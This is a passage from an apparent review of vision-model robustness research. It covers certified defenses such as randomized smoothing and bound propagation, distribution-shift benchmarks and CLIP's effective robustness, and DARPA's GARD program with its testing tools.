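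A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. Dividing the radius of 1.16 by √d gives 0.003, or about three-quarters of one step on the scale of 0 to 255. RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255 would require an l2 radius of 6.1. Because of the sampling cap, σ would then have to be at least 1.6, well above the level at which clean accuracy had dropped to 44%. For CIFAR-10 images, √d is only 55, so the same radius of 1.16 covers about 5/255.

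Cohen and colleagues hoped that a different kind of noise would suit other budgets, but two papers from February 2020 largely ruled this out for l-infinity. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) considered a base classifier whose answer depends only on the sum of the pixel values. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each value gives the sum a standard deviation of only σ√d, because most of the noise cancels. An attacker who adds ε to every value moves the sum by εd, with no cancellation. This shift matches the noise's standard deviation once ε is around σ/√d, whatever the noise's distribution. Gaussian noise comes within a constant factor of the best radius possible in a broad family of distributions, and uniform noise does worse.

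Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved a limit on random smoothing that holds even when the noise is correlated across pixels. If a test could reliably distinguish the noise around the original image from the noise around the attacked one, a base classifier could use that test to give the two images different labels. To certify every possible base classifier, the noise must therefore make the two images hard to tell apart. For a fixed l-infinity budget, this requires the noise variance to grow in proportion to the image's dimension d on at least 99% of the pixels, so the noise hides the content of a large enough image.

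Cohen and colleagues point out that a higher-resolution version of an image stays recognizable under more noise, because neighboring pixels repeat much of the same information. If the tolerable σ grows as fast as √d, the per-pixel guarantee stays the same as resolution rises, but it remains small. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) is one later attempt to ease the dimension problem by smoothing in lower-dimensional spaces.

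Both impossibility results apply because smoothing uses only the base classifier's votes. A method that uses the network's weights can do better.

### Carrying intervals through a network

Bound propagation uses the weights. Consider a classifier for images of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, that answers "flat" if the pixels are similar and "edge" if they differ. It has two neurons, and each applies a ReLU, the common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero:

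- h₁ = ReLU(z₁), where z₁ = x₁ − x₂
- h₂ = ReLU(z₂), where z₂ = x₂ − x₁
- margin = 0.3 − h₁ − h₂, and the answer is "flat" if the margin is positive

Take an image with both pixels at 0.5 and an l-infinity budget of 0.1. The pixels can end up at most 0.2 apart, so the margin is always at least 0.1 and the answer is safe. Interval bound propagation tries to prove this one layer at a time:

1. Each pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
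2. z₁ and z₂ each lie between −0.2 and 0.2.
3. After the ReLU, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2.
4. The margin is at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1.

The proof fails even though the classifier is robust. Since z₂ is always −z₁, at most one of the two neurons can be positive at a time. The intervals don't capture this relationship, so they include the impossible case in which both neurons reach 0.2.

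The loss compounds with depth. Suppose one layer turns a and b into a + b and a − b, and the next recovers a and b by taking half the sum and half the difference of those outputs. If the intervals for a and b each have width w, the intervals after the first layer have width 2w, and so do those after the second. Ten such pairs of layers would leave every value unchanged but widen the intervals by a factor of 1,024.

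Intervals are very cheap. Gowal and colleagues needed only about as much computation as running the network twice.

### Lines in place of intervals

Linear relaxation keeps more of the connections between neurons. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a widely used version called CROWN. If a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, the ReLU's output lies between two straight lines:

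αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

In the two-pixel example, l is −0.2 and u is 0.2, so h₁ is at most (z₁ + 0.2)/2 and h₂ is at most (z₂ + 0.2)/2. Substituting these bounds shows that the margin is at least 0.1 − (z₁ + z₂)/2. Since z₁ + z₂ is always 0, the margin is at least 0.1, which is the exact answer.

In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and works backward, replacing the ReLUs in each layer with lines that bound them from above or below. It chooses the upper or lower line for each neuron by the sign of its weight, so the result is always a valid bound. At the input, this leaves a linear formula a·x + c in the pixels. Its lowest value within an l-infinity budget of ε is a·x₀ + c − ε · Σ|aᵢ|, where x₀ is the original image. The sum in this formula is the same one that made linear classifiers easy to attack. CROWN handled a network with over 10,000 neurons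 in about a minute on one processor core, and it also works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

The lines still leave some slack. At z = 0, the upper line in the example gives 0.1, while the ReLU gives 0. A neuron adds slack only if its input can be on either side of zero, and this is true of more neurons when the budget is larger.

### Splitting the problem into cases

CROWN is an incomplete verifier. If its bound on the margin is positive, the image is safe; if not, the image may be vulnerable or the bound may just be loose. A complete verifier always gives a definite answer if it has enough time, but it can take extremely long because the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly. Reluplex, an early complete verifier, could take several hours on a network of 300 neurons, according to Zhang and colleagues.

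Branch and bound turns a fast incomplete verifier into a complete one. It picks a neuron whose input could have either sign and handles the two cases separately. Within each case that neuron is linear, so it doesn't loosen the bound. If the bound is still not positive, the verifier splits on another neuron, and with n such neurons there may be 2ⁿ cases.

In the two-pixel example, one split is enough even with plain intervals. If z₁ is negative, h₁ is 0 and the margin is at least 0.1. If z₁ is zero or positive, z₂ cannot be positive, so h₂ is 0 and the margin is again at least 0.1. But the second case works only if the verifier uses the condition on z₁ when it bounds z₂. Otherwise the interval for z₂ is still −0.2 to 0.2, and the proof fails as before.

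Earlier verifiers enforced such conditions with linear programming solvers, which are slow and hard to run on graphics cards. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead added a term with an adjustable multiplier β to the linear bound for each split neuron. Any β of zero or more gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve it with a few gradient steps and stop at any point without risking a false proof.

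On a standard set of 100 verification problems for one CIFAR-10 network, a newer method cut the average time from 2,368 seconds with an older solver-based method to 118 seconds. It also cut the share of problems unsolved after an hour from 36% to 3%. α,β-CROWN, a tool built on the newer method, had the highest score at VNN-COMP 2021, the annual verification competition.

Better verifiers changed what researchers could say about existing networks. Wang and colleagues compared several methods on 200 images each for two small networks that had gone through adversarial training:

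| Method | Digits, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN alone | 1.0% proved | 35.5% proved |
| Semidefinite relaxation (over 20 hours per image) | 43.4% proved | 39.6% proved |
| Beta-CROWN with branch and bound | 70.5% proved | 44.0% proved |
| Upper limit from PGD attacks | 76.5% | 50.0% |

The digit network was the same in every row. A certified accuracy of 1% could result from a fragile network or a weak verifier, and here the weak verifier was mostly the cause. For the remaining 6% of images in each column, neither an attack nor a proof had succeeded.

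### Training networks to be provable

The networks in that table were small, and verifying a large network after ordinary training was not feasible. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled past about 100,000 neurons. The alternative was certified training, which means training the network so that a particular kind of proof will succeed. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* did this by enclosing all the outputs an attacker could reach in a simpler convex shape and training the network to classify everything inside that shape correctly.

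Gowal and colleagues used plain intervals instead. For each training image, they computed the lowest possible score of the right label and the highest possible score of every other label, as if the attacker could achieve all of these at once. The training loss combined the error on these worst-case scores with the error on the clean image. Training became unstable if they imposed the full budget immediately, so they raised it slowly from zero while increasing the weight on the worst-case error.

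Training with the loosest bounds produced the best networks in most of the tests. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, interval bounds alone proved 31.6% of test images robust, compared with the previous best of 21.8%. A much slower exact solver raised the figure only to 32.0%, because the network had adapted during training until the interval bounds were nearly exact. On a small digit-recognition network, each pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for the leading certified method.

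The cost was accuracy, and it was clearest on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, at a budget of 1/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.2% | 0% | none |
| Adversarial | 48.5% | 30.0% | none |
| Certified, with intervals | 16.0% | 9.1% | 6.1% |

A network that keeps its intervals narrow through every layer has less freedom to fit the data. Smoothing avoids that restriction, and on ImageNet this advantage outweighed its weakness against per-pixel budgets. A budget of 1/255 on a full-size picture requires an l2 radius of about 1.5, and Cohen and colleagues certified 19% of images at the larger radius of 2.0. That is at least three times the 6.1% from interval training, although the two tests used pictures of different sizes and smoothing's guarantee is statistical. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026),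 in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, still described the choice in similar terms, writing that verification is typically limited to smaller networks of known design, while smoothing can handle large ones but needs a lot of computation per image.

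## 2018 to 2026: distribution-shift benchmarks and models trained on web images

Attacks and certificates both concern changes within a stated budget. From 2018 on, other researchers built test sets that involve no attacker, made up of blurred photographs, drawings, newly collected photographs, or tissue slides from a different hospital. Classifiers did much worse on nearly all of them, and most training methods meant to help made little difference. In January 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned web images. It did far better than earlier models on most of the tests based on ImageNet, with no special method for handling shift. ChatGPT came out almost two years later, so larger vision models had disrupted this line of research well before language models drew attention from it.

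### Blur, new photographs and drawings

ImageNet-C is the standard test of how well classifiers handle damaged images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They used software to apply 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on the same corruptions.

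A model's score for one corruption is the sum of its error rates at the five levels, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The mean corruption error is the average of these scores over all 15 corruptions, times 100. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, compared with 100 for AlexNet, but it also made fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). The corruptions raised the two networks' error rates by about the same amount.

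In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second ImageNet test set, now known as ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected 10,000 photographs from the same website and period, and gave the people checking the labels the same instructions. Accuracy was still 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set, with the best model falling from 82.9% to 72.2%.

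Newer models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, and the ranking barely changed. This was evidence against overfitting, because years of tuning models on the same test images should have made the newest ones lose the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test set. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the drop to statistical bias in how the new set was assembled, and estimated that less than 3.6 points would remain without it.

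ImageNet-A was designed to be much harder. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected 7,500 unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 images and kept the 8,925 that ResNet-50 misclassified. They then limited repeats of the same mistake, which left 1,452 images, and picked 80 clear ones by hand. DenseNet-121, a network not used in the selection, scored about 2%, while the researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90%. The test is good evidence that different networks share weaknesses, but it cannot show how often they fail in ordinary use, because the images were chosen for having fooled a classifier.

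ImageNet-R contains 30,000 images of paintings, embroidery, toys, tattoos and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to exclude such pictures. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020), ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of photographs from those classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

### Specialized training against plain training

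A subfield called domain generalization was already working on such failures. It aims to train models on several sources of data so that they do well on an unseen source. In PACS, a common test, a model might learn to recognize seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings and cartoons, then be tested on sketches. Many of the specialized algorithms look for features that relate to the label in the same way in every training source, on the theory that the relationship will also hold in a new one.

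Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on seven datasets in a shared testbed, DomainBed. A developer facing a truly new source has no data from it, and so can't choose an algorithm's settings by seeing which work best there. They argued that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. When they implemented everything carefully, plain training, which pools the sources and minimizes the average error, matched the state of the art on all seven datasets.

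The usual definition of the task does not address pretrained weights, a gap that became important later. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) pointed this out. A network pretrained on another dataset may already have seen images like those in the "unseen" source.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) moved closer to real applications. Its ten datasets include satellite images, product reviews and program code as well as medical images. Camelyon17, the best-known medical one, has small image patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect whether a patch contains tumor. Ordinary training gave about 93% accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals and about 70% at a hospital left out of training. Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large accuracy drops and left out real shifts that hardly hurt standard models,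 so WILDS doesn't show how common large drops are.

Test-time adaptation lets a model adjust after deployment. Tent, a method from 2020, takes a batch of unlabeled images, such as a few dozen foggy ones, and recalculates the averages that each layer uses to rescale its signals. It then adjusts a small number of weights to make the network's answers more confident. Tent reduces errors on ImageNet-C, but its objective also improves when the network becomes more confident in wrong answers. *RDumb* (2023) tested the leading methods over long periods and found that all but one eventually did worse than a model that never adapted.

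### Effective robustness

More accurate models tend to do better on every test, so a gain on shifted data may have nothing to do with robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still ahead on the shifted data, although it lost 14 points and the first lost 5. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness:

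ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on ordinary test data, and acc₂ is its accuracy on shifted data. The function β gives the shifted accuracy that standard models with the same ordinary accuracy usually reach. The researchers estimated β by fitting a line to the scores of standard ImageNet models.

Recht and colleagues published a line for ImageNetV2 that is close enough for an example. On that line, a model's expected accuracy on ImageNetV2 is 1.11 times its accuracy on the original test, minus 20.2 points. ResNet-152 scores 78.3% on the original test, so its expected accuracy on ImageNetV2 is 66.7%. It scored 67.0%, so its effective robustness is 0.3 points, or practically nothing. A network with the same 78.3% that reached 72% on ImageNetV2 would have an effective robustness of 5.3 points.

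Taori and colleagues tested 204 models. Most methods meant to add robustness left models about as accurate on new photographs as their standard ImageNet accuracy predicted. The clearest exceptions had trained on much more data, but their gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes scored 2.1 percentage points above the prediction, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures scored 1.5 points above it. One network trained on 300 million Google images scored 0.23 points below it.

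Adversarial training helped with one kind of shift, small differences between neighboring video frames, where effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one dataset. But adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks had lost so much ordinary accuracy that they still scored 8.5 points lower on those frames than ResNet-50 networks without adversarial training.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues disagreed with the conclusion that robustness to artificial damage rarely carries over to natural shifts. They trained ResNet-50 on heavily distorted pictures, and its error rate on ImageNet-R fell from 63.9% to 53.2%, with almost no change on ordinary photographs. Ten times as much labeled data barely helped, and adversarial training made the result worse. But no method helped much with photographs of storefronts in a different country, where the error rate roughly doubled. Training on distorted images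 teaches a network to rely less on texture, which helps it recognize drawings but does little for French shop signs. The two groups were largely studying different shifts, so both sets of results can be correct.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same straight-line pattern across many more datasets and models. In their definition, it holds when every model satisfies

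|Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) − a · Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy)| ≤ ε

for some fixed slope a and small ε. Φ⁻¹ is the conversion from probabilities to standard deviations that also appears in randomized smoothing, and here it straightens out the curve near 0% and 100%. If the pattern held everywhere with a positive slope, a developer could choose a model by its ordinary test accuracy and expect it to be among the best under shift as well.

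Models that do better on ordinary tests do not always do better under shift. Miller and colleagues themselves found a much weaker relationship between the two on Camelyon17. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Lin and colleagues found real data on which models that did better on ordinary tests did worse under shift. They also noted that some earlier studies had never observed this.

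### CLIP leaves the line

CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training scores the similarity of all N² picture-caption combinations in a batch of N captioned pictures, then adjusts both networks to raise the scores of the N true pairs and lower the rest. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each label, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the label whose caption scores highest. This requires no ImageNet training pictures.

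*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists scores for one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models. The model scored 63.4% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50. The line predicts 50.2% on ImageNetV2 for a model with that ImageNet score, but CLIP scored 56.0%, so its effective robustness was 5.8 points. It scored 69.2% on ImageNet-R, compared with 36.1% for ResNet-50, and 31.4% on ImageNet-A, compared with about 2% for DenseNet-121. Radford and colleagues, who built CLIP, reported that the largest version matched ResNet-50 on ImageNet and scored 77.1% on ImageNet-A.

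For years, specialized methods had barely raised models' accuracy under distribution shift above the level predicted by their standard test accuracy. A general-purpose model then exceeded that level by a wide margin, and researchers had to work out why.

### Varied data or familiar pictures?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in its training method, its use of language, the size of its training set and the kinds of images in that set. Fang and colleagues (2022) varied these separately and found that the mix of training images accounted for nearly all of the robustness, but this left open why the mix mattered. Web images might be varied enough to teach features that work anywhere, or they might include many renditions, such as sketches and paintings, so that ImageNet-R was never new to CLIP. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues had noticed in 2020 that Instagram contains renditions.

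Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested the second explanation on LAION, an open collection of captioned web images. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, had near-duplicates there. For each test picture, the researchers found the most similar image in ImageNet's own training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar than that. The test was then as unfamiliar to CLIP as to a network trained on ImageNet. They retrained CLIP on what was left:

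| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million from the web, plus ImageNet | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Same, without 8.3 million close to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Same, without 12.4 million close to any of six test sets | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

A network trained only on ImageNet that reaches 68% accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test would score roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP still scored about 30 points higher than that when its training data excluded near-copies of the test pictures, so those copies could not be the main cause of its advantage.

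But deleting only the sketches most like the test sketches leaves the others in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the pruned collection, around 11 million images, still consisted of renditions. To remove the whole style, they labeled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions, and set the threshold so that 98% of the images accepted as photographs really were photographs. They then trained CLIP from scratch on the resulting 57 million photographs.

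On cleaned-up test sets, the photograph-only CLIP scored 39.7% on photographs and 17.8% on renditions. A CLIP trained on an equally large random sample of web images scored 37.0% and 39.6%. Replacing 13 million of the 57 million photographs with renditions raised the rendition score to 40.8%. On most rendition tests, the photograph-only score stayed near 0.4 times the mixed-training score as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests that more photographs would not close the gap.

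The 2024 experiment is the better test of whether CLIP can handle a style it has never seen, and it showed that CLIP mostly cannot. However, the photograph-only model kept all of CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, a set of household objects in odd positions. The variety of web photographs therefore helps with unusual photographs, while CLIP's advantage on drawings comes largely from having trained on drawings. This dependence on training data matters little to a developer whose conditions are common on the web, but a great deal for a rare kind of scanner or sensor, whose images may be almost absent from web data.

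### Why fine-tuning loses the gain

Developers usually fine-tune a model like CLIP, meaning they train it further on images from their own task. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raises the model's accuracy on the standard test set by many percentage points but removes part of its robustness to distribution shift.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) explains one way fine-tuning can reduce accuracy under distribution shift. Fine-tuning typically adds a final layer with random weights, which makes large errors early in training. Correcting those errors also changes the rest of the network. The features that the training images use change, while features that matter only for other images stay roughly as they were. The final layer then adapts to the changed features and no longer fits the old ones. Across ten datasets, fine-tuning the whole network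 gave 2% higher accuracy on images from the training distribution and 7% lower accuracy on shifted images than training only the final layer.

Wortsman and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a very cheap remedy called WiSE-FT. They averaged the weights of the network before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

With α at 0.5, each weight is halfway between its old and new value. The averaged network still works because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, whereas averaging two unrelated networks would produce nonsense. The average also behaves somewhat like a vote between the two models, which make different mistakes. On five shifted versions of ImageNet, WiSE-FT beat earlier fine-tuning methods by 4 to 6 points, and it raised ordinary accuracy by 1.6 points. It needs no extra computation when the model is in use. It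 can only preserve robustness from pretraining, so it doesn't help with images that CLIP could not handle before fine-tuning.

### Shifts that are new to web-trained models

If web collections already contain blur, snow and JPEG damage, ImageNet-C no longer tests models trained on them under unfamiliar conditions. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found such pictures in LAION by searching for the names of the corruptions. They designed six distortions that the web is unlikely to contain. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, another pastes stickers over it, and a third cuts it into bent vertical lines. The benchmark has more than 130,000 images in 16 broad classes. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40 from it.

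The scores spread out again, with one of the larger CLIP-based models getting 99.8% of the undistorted pictures right, 88.2% with a checkerboard of light and dark patches over them, 45.2% as mosaics and 24.6% under stickers. To check that the pictures were still solvable, Li and colleagues trained the same model on distorted pictures, and its sticker score rose to 67.4%. This also shows that the benchmark could become less useful once developers train on such images.

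Nineteen people also took the test in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to view each picture. The best models did about as well as the best person on three distortions and far better on the other three. Only a few years earlier, people had easily beaten classifiers on distorted images. But the models' mistakes overlapped only weakly with people's, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models use cues such as leftover background pixels.

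This result is more encouraging than the 2024 result on drawings. The two are compatible, because a model trained on nearly everything on the web can cope with some new distortions of photographs even though a model trained only on photographs does badly on drawings. LAION-C has an unavoidable weakness as a safety test, since its distortions had to be artificial to be new. They therefore don't occur in real use. A car's camera, for example, will never encounter a stop sign made of bent vertical lines.

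### Tests that reward shortcuts

Other researchers questioned whether the older benchmarks had measured what people thought. They worry about spurious correlations, which are patterns in the training data that stop holding elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube will miss untreated patients.

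Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, worked out when a test can expose this kind of shortcut. Suppose a cow-or-camel classifier can use the background, which gives the right answer in 95% of training photographs, or the animal's shape, which gives it in 90% of photographs anywhere. If the background is still right in 92% of test photographs, a classifier that uses it scores higher than one that uses shape, and the benchmark rewards the shortcut. It scores lower if the background is right in only 40%. Only the second kind of shift tests for the problem, and it makes accuracy on the line disappear, because relying more on the background raises a model's accuracy on ordinary data and lowers it on shifted data.

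A strong linear correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is therefore a warning sign about the benchmark. Salaudeen and colleagues found one in most of the datasets they checked from DomainBed and WILDS. In DomainBed's main result, plain training may have matched the specialized methods partly because the tests did not penalize reliance on spurious correlations, which those methods were built to avoid.

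Average accuracy can also hide failures under distribution shift. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted images each one got right. Their program, OODSelect, then searched for a large subset of those images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. On chest X-rays from an unseen hospital system, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over the whole test set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 X-rays, about three-quarters of the total. Such subsets covered 25% and 40% of the images from two Camelyon17 hospitals, but only 6% of PACS.

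A search like this could find a reversal that arose by chance, so the researchers tested each subset on models that had not been used in the search. Random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the hardest images had correlations near zero, so neither size nor difficulty alone explains the reversal. The search cannot establish the cause. The X-ray subset had more patients with certain pleural conditions (disease of the lining around the lungs), which is a useful lead for a hospital but does not show which shortcut the models had learned.

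Better tests have not yet shown that the specialized methods work. Colored MNIST is a small test that clearly meets the stricter standard. The task is to classify a handwritten digit as low or high. The digit's color matches the correct answer in 90% of cases in one training set and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of test cases. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), plain training scored 27.2%, and a well-known method designed to find stable features scored lower. The paper's new method scored highest, at 45.2%, which is still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

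### Where the work went

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in 2024 that with the arrival of web-scale training, "the study of domain generalization mostly came to a halt". This overstates the decline in published work. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), for example, proposed a new method and tested it on Waterbirds, where birds appear against the wrong backgrounds, and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. Some of the older methods in its comparison did worse than plain training, much as in 2020. The claim is fairer about the subfield's influence on leading vision models, since their gains came from data.

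WILDS expanded for a while, and then became a source of data for other studies. WILDS 2.0 added unlabeled images, and *Wild-Time* (2022) built a related benchmark from seven datasets that change over the years. By 2025 researchers were using WILDS's tissue slides (Camelyon17) and online comments mainly to study benchmarks themselves. WILDS can still test how models trained on web images handle unfamiliar data. ImageNet's variants have partly lost this use, because drawings of dogs are much more common on the web than tissue slides.

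The distribution-shift workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, met in 2021 and 2022 to connect methods with applications. In 2023 it turned to foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as CLIP and GPT-4, with the subtitle "New Frontiers with Foundation Models". An early version of the 2024 study on drawings appeared at an ICML workshop called Foundation Models in the Wild. Wieland Brendel, a co-author of both CLIP studies and of LAION-C, had support from Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with AI safety, and from German public funds.

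Researchers now ask the same questions about models that take both images and text. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested these models for the kind of shortcut that Waterbirds measures, using a much wider range of everyday pictures. The best model scored 37.9%.

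## 2019 to 2026: DARPA's GARD program and other government funding

In February 2019 DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a four-year program to protect machine-learning systems from adversarial examples. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, said in *How to secure AI systems*, a 2023 episode of the Open Source Initiative's podcast, that it was the largest project of its kind he knew of. GARD ended in 2024. DARPA's next program on the subject, SABER, pays a team to attack military vehicles and drones to find out how badly they fail.

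### Aims and targets

DARPA's announcement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), cited the stop-sign attack and set three aims: a theory of why learned systems are vulnerable, defenses that work against many kinds of attack, and a testbed with realistic scenarios. Six days later DARPA published the solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019). The agency explained there that it wanted general defenses because adversarial training, though promising, was slow and protected a model only against the kind of change the developer had chosen in advance.

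DARPA divided the work into two technical areas. Several teams would develop theory and defenses, and one team would build the testbed. No organization could work in both areas, so none would evaluate its own defenses.

Every team building defenses had to protect still images plus audio, video or both. In the first 12 months, the systems used one sensor. The next 18 months added multiple cameras or microphones, as well as backdoors that an attacker plants by corrupting the training data. In the last 18 months, the systems combined different types of sensor, such as video with sound, and attackers had full knowledge of the model. Each phase had to include at least one test in the physical world. These requirements went well beyond the small pixel changes that Gilmer and colleagues had criticized a year earlier.

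DARPA excluded attacks on military systems from GARD because the program was basic research. It also excluded robustness to ordinary noise. The teams had to use published attacks rather than invent new ones. The testbed team could adapt those attacks to each scenario, but the rule still limited the use of the custom-made attacks that had broken most earlier defenses.

Two scores measured success. Both use four accuracies on the same test:

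- N, with no attack and no defense
- P, under attack with no defense
- B, under attack with a standard defense, such as adversarial training
- M, under attack with the new defense

(M − P)/(N − P) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers. (M − P)/(B − P) compares its gain with that of the standard defense. The targets rose steeply:

| Phase | Share of lost accuracy recovered | Gain relative to standard defense, images | Gain relative to standard defense, sound and video |
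|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

The CIFAR-10 results of 2020 show roughly how ambitious these targets were. Ordinary training gave 95.2% clean accuracy and close to 0% under attack. The best network of 2020 had 65.9% robust accuracy, so it recovered 0.69 of the accuracy lost under attack. Its gain was 1.5 times that of the adversarially trained network of 2017, which had 44.0% robust accuracy. The 2020 network would have passed phase 1 but missed both phase 2 targets, one narrowly and the other by a wide margin.

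The phase 3 target was impossible on this test because the standard defense recovered 44.0% of the lost accuracy, and three times that is 132%. Tripling the gain is possible only where the standard defense recovers at most a third of the loss. A hundredfold gain on sound and video is possible only if the standard defense recovers at most 1%, so DARPA apparently expected adversarial training to be nearly useless there. GARD planned to test on much larger images than CIFAR-10's, where the standard defense might have done worse and left more room for improvement.

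### What the teams built

Draper counted about 15 partners. Universities did most of the work and developed most of the defense algorithms, while companies did most of the testing. Intel led one team with Georgia Tech, in a four-year joint effort that Intel called "multimillion-dollar." The team began with object detectors and tried to add checks that their detections were coherent in space, time and meaning. For instance, an object detected as a stop sign in one video frame and a speed-limit sign in the next would fail such a check.

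The most visible products were testing tools. In December 2021, DARPA released a set of them from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research (DARPA 2021). The main one was Armory, a testbed built by Two Six. A user writes a configuration file for an evaluation, and Armory runs the evaluation in a software container, a sealed environment that behaves the same on any computer (Two Six Labs, *Adversarial Robustness Test Bed*). Attacks and defenses follow a common format, so a tester can swap one attack for another without rewriting the defense. Armory's scenarios cover several types of data and threat model.

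The common format comes from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defenses. IBM started the library and later donated it to the Linux Foundation's AI arm, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. GARD paid to extend it. ART covers four types of attack: changing a model's inputs, corrupting its training data, copying the model through repeated queries, and extracting private information about the training data. Draper wanted developers to use ART while building a system, and separate test teams to use Armory before anyone bought or deployed the system.

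GARD also released APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that make an object detector miss or mislabel things. Google contributed a collection of defenses that its researchers already knew to be broken, each representing a common idea. Newcomers could practice attacking them, which addressed the field's shortage of people who could test defenses properly.

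Draper said in 2023 that theory lagged behind practice, and that the field had nothing like the rules in cryptography that relate key length to security. He didn't expect any single defense to hold up forever. He hoped that developers would all use ART, so that a new defense could reach them as quickly as a software update. This goal was more modest than that of the 2019 solicitation, which sought broad, principled defenses.

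### After the money stopped

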